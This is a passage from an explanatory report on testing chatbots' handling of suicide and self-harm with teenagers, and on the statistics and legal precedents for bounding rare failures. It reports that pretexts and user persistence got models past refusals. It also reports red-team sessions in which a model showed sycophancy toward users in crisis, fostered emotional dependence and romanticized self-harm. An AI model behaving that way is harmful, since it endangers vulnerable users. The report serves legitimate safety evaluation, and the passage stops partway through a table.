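The pretext raised Ash's failure rate 25-fold, to about the same level as Gemini 3 Flash's. It hardly affected GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 did slightly better with it. Newer models weren't consistently safer, since GPT-5.1 failed more than three times as often as GPT-5 on direct requests. Ash did best overall. Its own maker ran the study, but the researchers made the comparison fairer by switching off Ash's classifier and other product safeguards and giving none of the models a system prompt.

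An average can hide frequent failures on a single question. In another part of the study, the models responded to 30 questions about suicide, including six that clinicians had rated as very high risk. GPT-5.1 answered those six directly 13.7% of the time, but nearly all of those direct answers were to one question, which it answered directly in 81 of 100 attempts. A test that left out that question would have found that GPT-5.1 almost never answered very-high-risk questions directly.

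Independent testers still find that pretexts work on some recent chatbots. In a follow-up study by Schoene and Canca, most of the eight chatbots tested, but apparently not all, resisted pretexts on suicide and self-harm. The eight did far worse on the study's other conditions. Northeastern University, where both researchers work, reported failure rates of 81% for the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek across sensitive mental health questions, including questions about eating disorders and substance use. AB 1064 named both topics in the same item as self-harm, so a chatbot that never failed on suicide could still have violated that item.

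### Persistence and long red-teaming sessions

Users can sometimes get past a refusal just by asking again. In SAFE-Teen, when a simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal, failures on substance misuse rose by 11.9 percentage points without the teen-aware prompt, and failures on diagnosing mental illness rose by 11.8. In one conversation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeatedly declined to tell a 14-year-old that it loved them, then said it several times after more pleading.

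Chatbots also make more omissions when users persist. When the teenager turned down outside help, chatbots without the prompt failed on emotional dependence 17.6 percentage points more often, usually by doing nothing about the teenager's reliance on them. With the prompt, the increase was 1.6 points.

Rein and colleagues published a more extreme test alongside DistressBench. Trained red-teamers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive model. They recorded at least one violation in 18 conversations. The most common was sycophancy toward someone in crisis, in 15 conversations, followed by fostering emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions, in ten each. One conversation contained all five types of violation, including romanticizing or justifying suicide and self-harm, so at least one involved encouragement. Most of the other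 violations fall outside the narrow definition.

A rate of 18 in 20 is weak evidence of how the model behaves with ordinary users, because the red-teamers were trying to cause failures, half of the conversations concerned psychosis, and only four involved a user under 18. One configuration of the same model scored 98.1 out of 100 overall on K-Bench, which placed it 32nd of 125. A model can do very well in simulated conversations of up to 20 turns and still fail over 40 exchanges with a determined person, as some teenagers are.

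### Simulated users and bare models

SAFE-Teen used simulated teenagers, and no real teenager took part or checked whether they sounded right. Clinicians compared two candidate simulators. The one that Mock and colleagues chose received 12 ratings, seven of "very realistic" and five of "mostly realistic". These ratings are encouraging, but clinicians know how teenagers talk to clinicians, which may differ from how teenagers type to a chatbot.

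Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated users' language with that of real people talking to a mental health chatbot and found the two similar. However, the original studies had excluded people at risk, so the comparison doesn't validate the simulated users at risk, who matter most here. Simulated users could make the chatbots look worse by disclosing too much too neatly, which makes the chatbots' omissions obvious, or better by being too cooperative, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

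A product may also be safer or more dangerous than the bare model it runs on. ChatGPT has output filters, parental controls and safety notes that a model reached through an API may lack, so a child using the app may be safer than these tests suggest. A companion app can add a persona, a memory of what the user has confided and a system prompt that encourages intimacy, all of which could make the same model more dangerous.

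### Judge models and interested authors

Judge models are the only practical way to grade 32,555 conversations, and on average their grades match clinicians' grades about as well as clinicians' grades match each other. In K-Bench, the judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. In SAFE-Teen, the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the clinicians' majority view 91% of the time, but most of those matches were about whether a criterion applied at all. Only 58 comparisons were about the quality of a reply, and agreement on them was moderate (Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance, was 0.66). Sonnet 5.5 was also one of the 18 chatbots tested, so it graded its own replies.

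Even a good judge can overstate the rate of a rare event, because its false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as they do with crisis classifiers. If ten replies in 10,000 encourage self-harm, and the judge catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the measured rate will be 1.1% when the true rate is 0.1%. Having people check every flagged reply would remove the false alarms but would not find the reply the judge missed. Encouragement is probably rare enough for false alarms to distort its measured rate, but an omission rate of 52% is too high to be mostly judging errors.

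Several authors have a commercial interest in the results, most clearly Slingshot AI. Kivira Health, a mental health company, partly funded K-Bench, and the company's chief technology officer led the study with his wife, a psychologist. Vals AI sells model testing. Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064. K-Bench's test conversations are kept secret so that developers can't train on them, which is sensible but also prevents outsiders from checking them.

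Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model, leads the DistressBench rankings. Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025, and one of the three judges was also a Meta model. Rein and colleagues rescored the replies without that judge and then with three entirely different ones, and Muse Spark 1.2 came first each time. But it also wrote by far the longest replies, and it dropped to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length.

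The results still have some value because teams with different funders and different judges agree that omissions are frequent and that some models are much safer than others.

### The lowest failure rates so far

The best results show that developers can greatly reduce some failures with existing technology. With the teen-aware prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 10.5% of the acute-harm criteria, while Gemini 4 Argon, also a flagship model from late 2026, failed 30.2%. A plaintiff could cite a gap like that to argue that a safer design was feasible.

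The gap is much smaller for harmful suggestions. In DistressBench, the best model was only 2.5 percentage points ahead of the median, so most developers have reached a similar level. The remaining failures may be hard cases, or replies that clinicians would disagree about.

The lowest rate of potentially harmful replies to direct requests about suicide and self-harm was 4 in 1,000, from Ash, a specialized product. Its rate rose to 100 in 1,000 when the requests included a simple pretext. No study here measures how often a consumer chatbot with all its safeguards on encourages self-harm in conversations with real children, the figure that would matter most under AB 1064. None comes close to measuring a rate as low as one in a million.

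Some tests did record zeros. GPT-5 gave no direct answers in 600 attempts at the six very-high-risk questions. Each question was asked 100 times, so the result shows that GPT-5 was consistent on those six but gives little evidence of how it would answer others. In the same study, GPT-5 gave potentially harmful replies 12% of the time to ten different prompts about suicide and self-harm.

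## How many tests it takes to support a failure rate

A chatbot that passes every test may still fail when people use it. But the more tests it passes without a failure, the lower the upper limit on how often it is likely to fail.

### The rule of three

Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of conversations of some kind, and a tester draws n conversations of that kind at random. If they are independent, the chance that none of them contains a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large, a clean record is very unlikely, so a tester who gets one can rule out large values of p. By convention, the cutoff is a chance of 5%. The highest rate that the tester can't rule out satisfies

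(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The result is a 95% upper confidence bound, which means that if the true failure rate were above it, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. The probability that the true rate is below the bound isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what was known about the chatbot beforehand. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

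| Tests, all clean | 95% upper bound | Failures a week still possible in a million at-risk conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 718 | 0.42% (1 in 240) | 4,200 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% (1 in 3,300) | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 1 |

The top row uses the number of conversations in DistressBench. A model that passed all of them could still fail once in every 240 conversations. Based on OpenAI's estimate, a million at-risk conversations a week is realistic for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 failures a week, or more than 5,000 a year.

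A chatbot also needs a true failure rate well below the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is 1 in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. Even if its true rate is 1 in 100,000, it has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in those 30,000 tests.

### When the test finds failures

The rule of three covers only clean records. When a test of n conversations finds x failures, testers can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, a method from 1934 that Nazeri and colleagues apply to language models. Its upper end, p_U, is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have a chance of only 2.5%. Its lower end, p_L, is the rate at which x or more failures would have that chance:

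Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) × p_Uᵏ × (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025

Σ (k = x to n) C(n, k) × p_Lᵏ × (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k conversations out of n. For 10,000 tests, the intervals are as follows.

| Failures in 10,000 tests | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.037% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.006% to 0.088% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.048% to 0.18% |

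With no failures, the upper end is slightly above the rule of three's 0.03%, because this method reserves half of the 5% for errors at the lower end. A tester who cares only about the upper end can use the whole 5% there. On that basis, a single failure raises the number of tests needed to support a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 30,000 to about 47,000.

The operator can't avoid this by fixing the one failure and rerunning the same conversations. The fix targeted a conversation in the test, so the second result will understate the chatbot's failure rate. The operator needs to test a fresh sample of conversations.

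### What the judge misses

The calculations so far assume that the grader catches every failure. If a judge model catches only 90% of them, it will flag conversations at a rate of 0.9p. Zero flags in 10,000 tests then puts an upper limit of 0.03% on 0.9p, so the upper limit on p is 0.03%/0.9, or about 0.033%.

That correction is small, but it assumes the judge catches 90% of failures, and that rate has to be measured. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found that judge models caught between 77.4% and 84.9% of the ratings that clinicians had marked as potentially very harmful. The lowest of those rates would raise the bound to 0.039%. Their category included missed warning signs, so judges could catch a higher or lower share of responses that outright encourage self-harm.

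A judge's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches, is difficult to measure when failures are rare, because a random sample of replies may contain hardly any. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, describes a partial solution. Without looking at the judge's verdicts, the researchers selected 72 replies from the kinds of questions and prompts most likely to produce unsafe answers. The judge caught all seven replies that the clinicians considered unsafe, after the exclusion of one clinician whose ratings diverged from the others'.

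A judge that catches only 65% of failures would still catch seven out of seven about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). Using 65% raises the bound from 0.033% to 0.046%. Combining two statements that each have 95% confidence guarantees only 90% confidence in the result.

Zero flags support no bound on the failure rate unless someone has measured the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated quality check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, which by the rule of three would suggest a defect rate below 3%, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The judge model's written comments had often described such problems, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed never used the judge's scores. The judge was also worst at problems that depended on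 several turns of conversation, so a similar judge may miss replies like the alleged "come home" message in the Setzer case. A tester can guard against both weaknesses by planting known failures among the test conversations and counting how many the check flags.

### What the judge wrongly flags

A judge also makes false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

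true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of harmless replies that the judge correctly passes. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and flags 1.089% of conversations. The formula gives a true failure rate of 0.1%. But if the specificity is actually 99.1%, the result is 0.21%, and if it is 98.9%, the result is below zero. So the correction is nearly useless for rare failures unless the tester knows the specificity very precisely. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that corrected estimates can also get much worse as the judge's quality falls.

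Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for certifying that a failure rate is below a chosen limit. People grade a small set of replies to estimate an automated judge's error rates. The judge then grades a much larger set, and the model passes only if the share of flagged replies is below a threshold that includes a margin for uncertainty in those estimates. The procedure keeps the chance of certifying an unsafe model at or below a level chosen in advance, such as 5%.

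The paper's main example uses a limit of 25%, with 100 replies graded by people and 10,000 by the judge. Suppose the limit is instead 1 in 10,000, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and catches 90% of failures. The judge would then flag 1.0089% of replies from a model exactly at the limit and 1% from a perfect model. By the paper's formula, people would have to grade about 3.4 million harmless replies to give a perfect model a 50% chance of passing.

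Having people read every flagged conversation is much cheaper, since a 1% false alarm rate produces only about 300 false alarms in 30,000 tests. The tester then has to correct mainly for the failures the judge missed.

### Many versions of the same conversation

Test designers often write a limited number of scenarios and generate many versions of each. If a chatbot handles one version of a scenario well, it will probably handle the others well too, so each extra version provides less evidence than a new scenario would. Statisticians calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would be equally informative:

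effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each scenario, and ρ is the correlation between their results. ρ is 0 if the results for versions of one scenario are no more alike than those for any two conversations, and 1 if all versions of a scenario always get the same result.

With 500 scenarios, 20 versions of each and a correlation of 0.5 between results for versions of the same scenario, the 10,000 tests provide as much information as 10,000/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 950, independent tests. This raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.03% to about 0.3%. The table adds the corrections one at a time.

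| Assumption | Effective tests | 95% upper bound | Failures a week in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests, perfect judge | 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 |
| Judge catches 90% of failures | 10,000 | 0.033% | 330 |
| Also 20 versions of 500 scenarios, ρ = 0.5 | 950 | 0.35% | 3,500 |
| The same, but ρ = 1 | 500 | 0.67% | 6,700 |

The formula is only approximate when failures are this rare. The tester also can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every version of every scenario gets the same result. The tester has to use a value from a test with more failures or assume the worst case and count each scenario as one test, however many versions it has.

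Clustering like this is common. Mock and colleagues ran about 900 conversations for each combination of chatbot and prompt, all based on the same 106 scenarios. If conversations from the same scenario had a correlation of 0.5, those 900 would be worth about 190 independent tests. Observing no failures would have supported an upper bound of 1.6% on the failure rate, rather than the 0.33% that the rule of three gives for 900 independent tests.

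GPT-5 gave no direct answers in 600 attempts at six very-high-risk questions. At 95% confidence, that supports an upper bound of 0.5% on its rate of direct answers to those six questions. But six is a small sample of all such questions, and the upper bound on the share GPT-5 would answer is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. The result therefore can't rule out that GPT-5 would answer more than a third of similar questions.

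Researchers often ignore the problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. According to *evalci* (2026), a guide to a statistical software library, the correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the ones researchers usually report. If the correct standard error is three times as large, the effective sample is a ninth of the apparent one.

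Testing extra versions of a request is still useful, because wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about a one-in-eight-million chance of giving a harmful reply to the original wording, but a 28% chance for the worst of 25 rewordings.

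### Trying again

Most tests send each message once, but a user who gets a refusal can send it again. If a message has a probability p of producing a failure each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.001, 100 attempts give a 9.5% chance of at least one failure, and 1,000 attempts give 63%.

Angell and colleagues ran this experiment on five small open models, using 313 harmful requests of many kinds with no jailbreak. For each model, they generated one reply to each request with greedy decoding, then sampled 10,000 random replies to each. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6% to 74% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B.

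Some of the increase may be judging error. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would, from such errors alone, flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's replies. The general conclusion still holds, because a test with one reply per request can't detect failures that happen once in a thousand tries.

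The formula requires the failure probability for the particular message, so an average across messages can be misleading. Suppose one chatbot has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on every message, while another always fails on one message in 1,000 and never on the rest. Both have an average failure rate of 0.1%. A user who repeats a message 100 times has a 9.5% chance of getting a failure from the first chatbot but only a 0.1% chance from the second. To tell them apart, a tester has to send many different messages and repeat them many times.

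### Attackers and missing conversations

Like any measured failure rate, a bound applies only to the distribution of conversations used in the test. An operator can approximate ordinary use with past or simulated conversations, but deliberate attacks have no fixed distribution, because an attacker reads each reply, changes the next message accordingly and keeps whatever works. The failure rate under attack depends on the attacker's skill and patience, and it can rise suddenly if somebody posts a successful jailbreak online. A million failed attacks of known kinds therefore provide little evidence about whether a new kind will succeed.

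A tester can still estimate a failure rate by counting attackers instead of messages. If 30 red-teamers, chosen at random from a defined group, each spend ten hours attacking the model and none succeeds, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 10% of that group would succeed in ten hours. This bound doesn't apply to more skilled attackers or longer attacks.

Gaps in the test distribution matter for ordinary users too. Suppose one real at-risk conversation in 10,000 is of a kind the simulator never produces, perhaps because it mixes two languages, and the chatbot fails in a tenth of those. That adds ten failures per million conversations. Three million clean tests would appear to support a rate of one per million when the real rate was at least ten times that, and running more of the same tests wouldn't reveal the error.

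### Why an update restarts the count

The bound also applies only to the version the operator tested, including its system prompt, filters and settings. An update can change how the model responds to almost anything, sometimes for the worse, as GPT-5.1's results on direct requests showed. Tests that an old version passed are a reason for optimism about a new one, but the operator can't count them toward the new version's n.

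Testers sometimes give two versions of a model the same questions and compare the answers in pairs, which can reveal a difference with fewer tests than comparing two separate averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains the statistics. Pairing helps little when failures are very rare. If neither version fails in 10,000 conversations, there is no difference to analyze, and the new version could still fail once in 3,300 conversations.

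### The precedent of aircraft software

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described the same problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, supporting that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than three centuries. Butler and Finelli argued that combining several separately written programs wouldn't help, because showing that they fail independently would take a similarly impossible amount of testing.

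The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if the only evidence about a program is a period of running without failure, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot gets through 10,000 test conversations without a failure and there is no other evidence, the odds are about even that the next 10,000 will include one. A product with a million at-risk conversations a week has 10,000 of them in about 100 minutes.

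Chatbots are much easier to test than aircraft, because a simulated conversation takes minutes and an operator can run thousands at once. At an assumed cost of ten cents each, three million conversations would cost $300,000, which a large company can easily afford. Supporting a claim of less than one failure a year, at a million conversations a week, would take 156 million tests without a failure and cost about $16 million. But the operator would need simulated users that covered almost everything real users do, and a judge that stayed equally accurate across all 156 million conversations. It would also have to repeat the tests after the next update.

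### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Researchers have developed ways to estimate rare failures without millions of tests. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal calculations to make a deliberately unsafe version, collect its replies, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

estimated failure rate = average of [harmful? × P(reply | original) / P(reply | unsafe version)]

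The term "harmful?" is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. Suppose the unsafe version produces a certain harmful reply 1% of the time and the original model produces it once in a million. In 1,000 samples from the unsafe version, the reply turns up about ten times, each with a weight of 0.0001. The average is ten times 0.0001 divided by 1,000, or one in a million, which matches the original model's rate. Finding the same reply by sampling the original model would typically take a million samples.

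In tests on small open models, this method matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require building an unsafe version of the model. The program starts many replies at once, pauses them at intervals, copies those that seem to be becoming harmful, and drops some of the others. It adjusts each reply's weight so that the total probability stays the same. On three kinds of harmful request to Llama 3.1 8B, its estimates differed from those of 10,000 ordinary samples by 14 to 26%, compared with 31 to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. A third method estimated a probability of exactly zero for a harmful reply that ordinary sampling had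 produced about once in 400 tries. That estimate is clearly wrong, but the comparison is otherwise imprecise, because a rate of one in 400 means only about 25 harmful replies in 10,000 samples.

That error shows the danger of using such methods to certify safety. They are most efficient when they concentrate on the places where someone expects harm, but they can miss harm elsewhere. They also need access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers rarely have for commercial chatbots. They depend on a judge and estimate the risk for only one message at a time. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their method to whole conversations with a simulated user but haven't tested the extension.

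### Proving that a model can fail

Nazeri and colleagues built a search program that gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, whereas an estimate may be too high or too low. The program treats the possible replies as a tree that branches at each token, and explores the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. The bound is valid however badly the search goes and, unlike a confidence bound, can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

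The search gives only a lower bound. For an upper bound, Nazeri and colleagues use ordinary sampling and the Clopper-Pearson interval. The two bounds can be far apart. For one request to Llama 3.2 3B, the search proved that the probability of a harmful reply was at least 4 in 10 million, while sampling with the same small amount of computation showed only that it was probably below 5.2%. The lower bound can also be far below the actual probability. In another experiment, about 9% of ordinary samples were harmful, but the search could prove only that the probability was at least 4 in a billion.

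On the strictest reading of AB 1064, any lower bound above zero for a reply that encourages self-harm would have proved a violation, and the search would have supplied the reply as evidence. A small lower bound could not have proved compliance. The method would need some adjustment for self-harm because it assumes that once a reply becomes harmful, nothing that follows can make it harmless. That assumption works for a list of dangerous ingredients but not always for encouragement, since a reply might begin with a sentence that encourages self-harm in order to condemn it.

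### Forecasting from small tests

All these methods measure the risk from particular messages, but an operator also wants to know the risk from the worst of a million messages it hasn't tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict that risk from a few hundred or a thousand messages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes forecasting when failures will emerge at scale from measuring the probability of a particular failure.

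For each test message, Jones and colleagues work out the probability, p, that the model's reply will show the unwanted behavior. They convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), and look at the ten messages with the highest scores. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of messages, and the forecast extends that line to larger numbers of messages.

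Suppose the riskiest of 100 messages has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend is a straight line, −ln p falls by another third each time the number of messages grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 messages should have about a 0.2% chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. The operator would have a warning of serious trouble even if no test had produced a failure.

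Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 messages to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler statistical model were too low 72% of the time.

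Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, because that takes little compute, so they missed replies that gave the same information in different words. Angell and colleagues later measured the probability of any harmful reply instead. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and their predictions were fairly accurate.

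Jones and colleagues never forecast beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of messages. They assumed that test messages and real ones came from the same population, and that attackers didn't adapt. They also fit the line to only ten points, so a different sample of test messages can change the forecast considerably. A tenfold error may be acceptable in an early warning, but in a safety claim it could mean 100 failures a week instead of 10.

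## How other safety laws turn absolute words into measurable tests

Regulators usually deal with absolute words by choosing a tolerable failure rate and a way to demonstrate it. They do this for "sterile", which sounds as absolute as AB 1064's "not foreseeably capable", because no manufacturer can prove by testing that every syringe it sells is free of living microbes. The main exception is a US ban on food additives that cause cancer, where the courts refused to let regulators set a tolerable rate.

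### Sterile medical devices

Manufacturers describe sterility as the probability that a living microbe remains on an item after treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Submission and Review of Sterility Information in Premarket Notification (510(k)) Submissions* (2024) recommends a probability of one in a million for most devices labeled sterile, and one in a thousand for those that touch only intact skin. A European standard for sterile devices also uses one in a million.

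Nobody checks a million syringes. *Sterility Assurance Across-Sectors*, a review article, describes a common shortcut called the half-cycle method. The manufacturer puts a million highly resistant spores in the part of the product that is hardest to sterilize, finds how long the process takes to kill them, and then doubles the time. This works because each equal period of exposure kills about the same fraction of the survivors. If D is the time needed to kill 90% of them, the number expected to survive after time t is

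N(t) = N(0) × 10^(−t/D)

The manufacturer observes that a million spores fall to about one after six periods of length D, then calculates that the expected number after six more periods is one-millionth.

The calculation is believable because microbes die predictably, the test spores are harder to kill than the microbes normally found on the product, and the manufacturer monitors conditions such as temperature or radiation dose during routine production. The review also cites studies by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that found no hospital infections linked to devices sterilized in their final packaging. New sterilization methods lack this record, so the FDA intends to inspect the factory before clearing devices that use them.

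The same industry can't show that it meets the one-in-a-million level where it has no such regularity to rely on. A device stays sterile only if its package stays sealed, and current practice doesn't demonstrate that packages still meet that level at the end of their shelf life. According to the review, showing this with leak tests would take about three million samples, the same number that the rule of three gives for chatbot conversations.

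### Child-resistant packaging

Congress avoided absolute wording in the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970. Packaging for dangerous household products has to be "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time, but the definition explicitly doesn't require it to stop every child.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission turned this into percentages, listed in *Poison Prevention Packaging* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. For an ordinary reclosable package, at least 85% of the children in a test must fail to open it in the first five minutes. At least 80% must still have failed after ten minutes, during which they are shown how to open it. For most products, at least 90% of a panel of older adults must be able to use the package.

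The testers start with 50 children aged 42 to 51 months, in a familiar place such as their nursery school. The package passes if no more than three children open it in the first five minutes and no more than five in the full ten. It fails if at least 11 open it in the first five minutes or at least 15 in the full ten. If the result is in between, the testers add groups of 50, up to 200 children in all.

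The test for child-resistant packaging doesn't require a theory of how children open bottles, because a panel of 200 children is large enough to check a success rate of 80%. The children are close in age to those at risk, and they try to open the package much as they would at home. Failure is easy to recognize because a child either opens it or doesn't. The package must keep working for the number of openings that is normal for its size and contents, so the result should also apply to a bottle already in use at home.

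A failure rate of up to 20% would be far too high if the cap were the only protection, but the cap is a backup for when an adult leaves the bottle within a child's reach. The adult panel screens out bottles that nobody can open, which would get a perfect score on the children's test. AB 1064 had no equivalent check on chatbots that refuse to talk about suicide.

### "Extremely improbable" in aviation

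US rules for large passenger aircraft require any catastrophic system failure to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains that such a failure is not expected during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. This means a rate of about one per billion flight hours or less.

British regulators arrived at that figure in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and divided the allowance equally:

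10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The famous one in a billion is therefore a share of a risk budget, based on rough estimates, and nobody measured it.

Manufacturers can't measure it either, as Butler and Finelli showed for software, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts. Suppose a catastrophe requires two components to fail in the same hour, and each fails independently once in 100,000 hours. The chance of both failing is one in ten billion per hour. The manufacturer has to show that the failures are independent by looking for shared causes, such as a fire, a common power supply or the same design error.

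The FAA doesn't rely only on calculated probabilities. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A calculated probability of one in a billion is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the agency accepts evidence of how rigorously the manufacturer specified, built and checked it.

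The aviation guidance defines a "not foreseeable" failure as one that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree won't happen, and manufacturers may not use probabilities to make that case. A court interpreting a chatbot law wouldn't have to follow this guidance, but it is a precedent for reading foreseeability so strictly that a tiny failure rate is no defense. Chatbot replies that encourage self-harm would be foreseeable in this sense, because chatbots have already produced them.

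### The benzene decision

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukemia at high exposures. OSHA presumed that no amount of a carcinogen was safe, so its policy was to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Four justices concluded in the lead opinion that "safe" does not mean "risk-free" and that OSHA first had to find a significant risk. A fifth justice voted against the limit for a different reason. The four described a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water as clearly insignificant, but wrote that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly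 breathing gasoline vapor significant. They left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million.

OSHA could probably have justified its limit. According to industry testimony, existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career that would be up to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which isn't far from the opinion's example of a significant risk. OSHA lost because it hadn't made the necessary finding. It later made that finding and, in 1987, adopted the limit of one part per million again. So a law that tolerates some risk can still lead to a strict limit.

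The statute's history also helped the industry. An early version would have protected workers from "any" impairment of health. Senator Peter Dominick asked whether that included mosquito bites in Florida, and complained that the bill seemed to promise lifelong protection "against any foreseeable hazard". Congress changed the wording to "material" impairment.

### The Delaney Clause

Under the Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, no food additive counts as safe if it is found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists usually test for this by feeding animals large doses of the substance. If they find that it causes cancer, the law bans it from food even at doses where the risk to people is minute, because the clause sets no acceptable rate of cancer.

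In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency found that four pesticides it had allowed in food were carcinogens. It refused to revoke its approvals because it considered the risk negligible, according to *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter. The federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that the refusal violated the Delaney clause. The case concerned processed food, where residues can become more concentrated. LexPlug's *Les v. Reilly*, a student case brief, explains that a residue could be within the limit on raw crops but above it in a product such as raisins.

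Another appeals court had already gone further in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), applying a similar clause for color additives. It held that the FDA couldn't approve one dye, Orange No. 17, even though the agency had estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion.

Four years after *Les*, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause's ban and told the EPA to set limits that give "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". The Act also required an extra tenfold safety margin for infants and children unless reliable data support a different one. Congress left the acceptable level of cancer risk to the EPA, which has generally used a lifetime risk of about one in a million as its benchmark.

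The clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the FDA relied on the version for color additives to revoke its approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye caused cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism doesn't occur in humans. An absolute rule like this can be harsh, but a candy maker can obey it by leaving out the dye. A chatbot operator can't remove the ability to encourage self-harm in the same way, because the model writes harmful sentences with the same vocabulary and calculations that it uses for kind ones.

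### What chatbots lack

The successful tests depend on conditions that chatbots meet only in part.

| Condition | Sterilization | Child-resistant packaging | Aircraft systems | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
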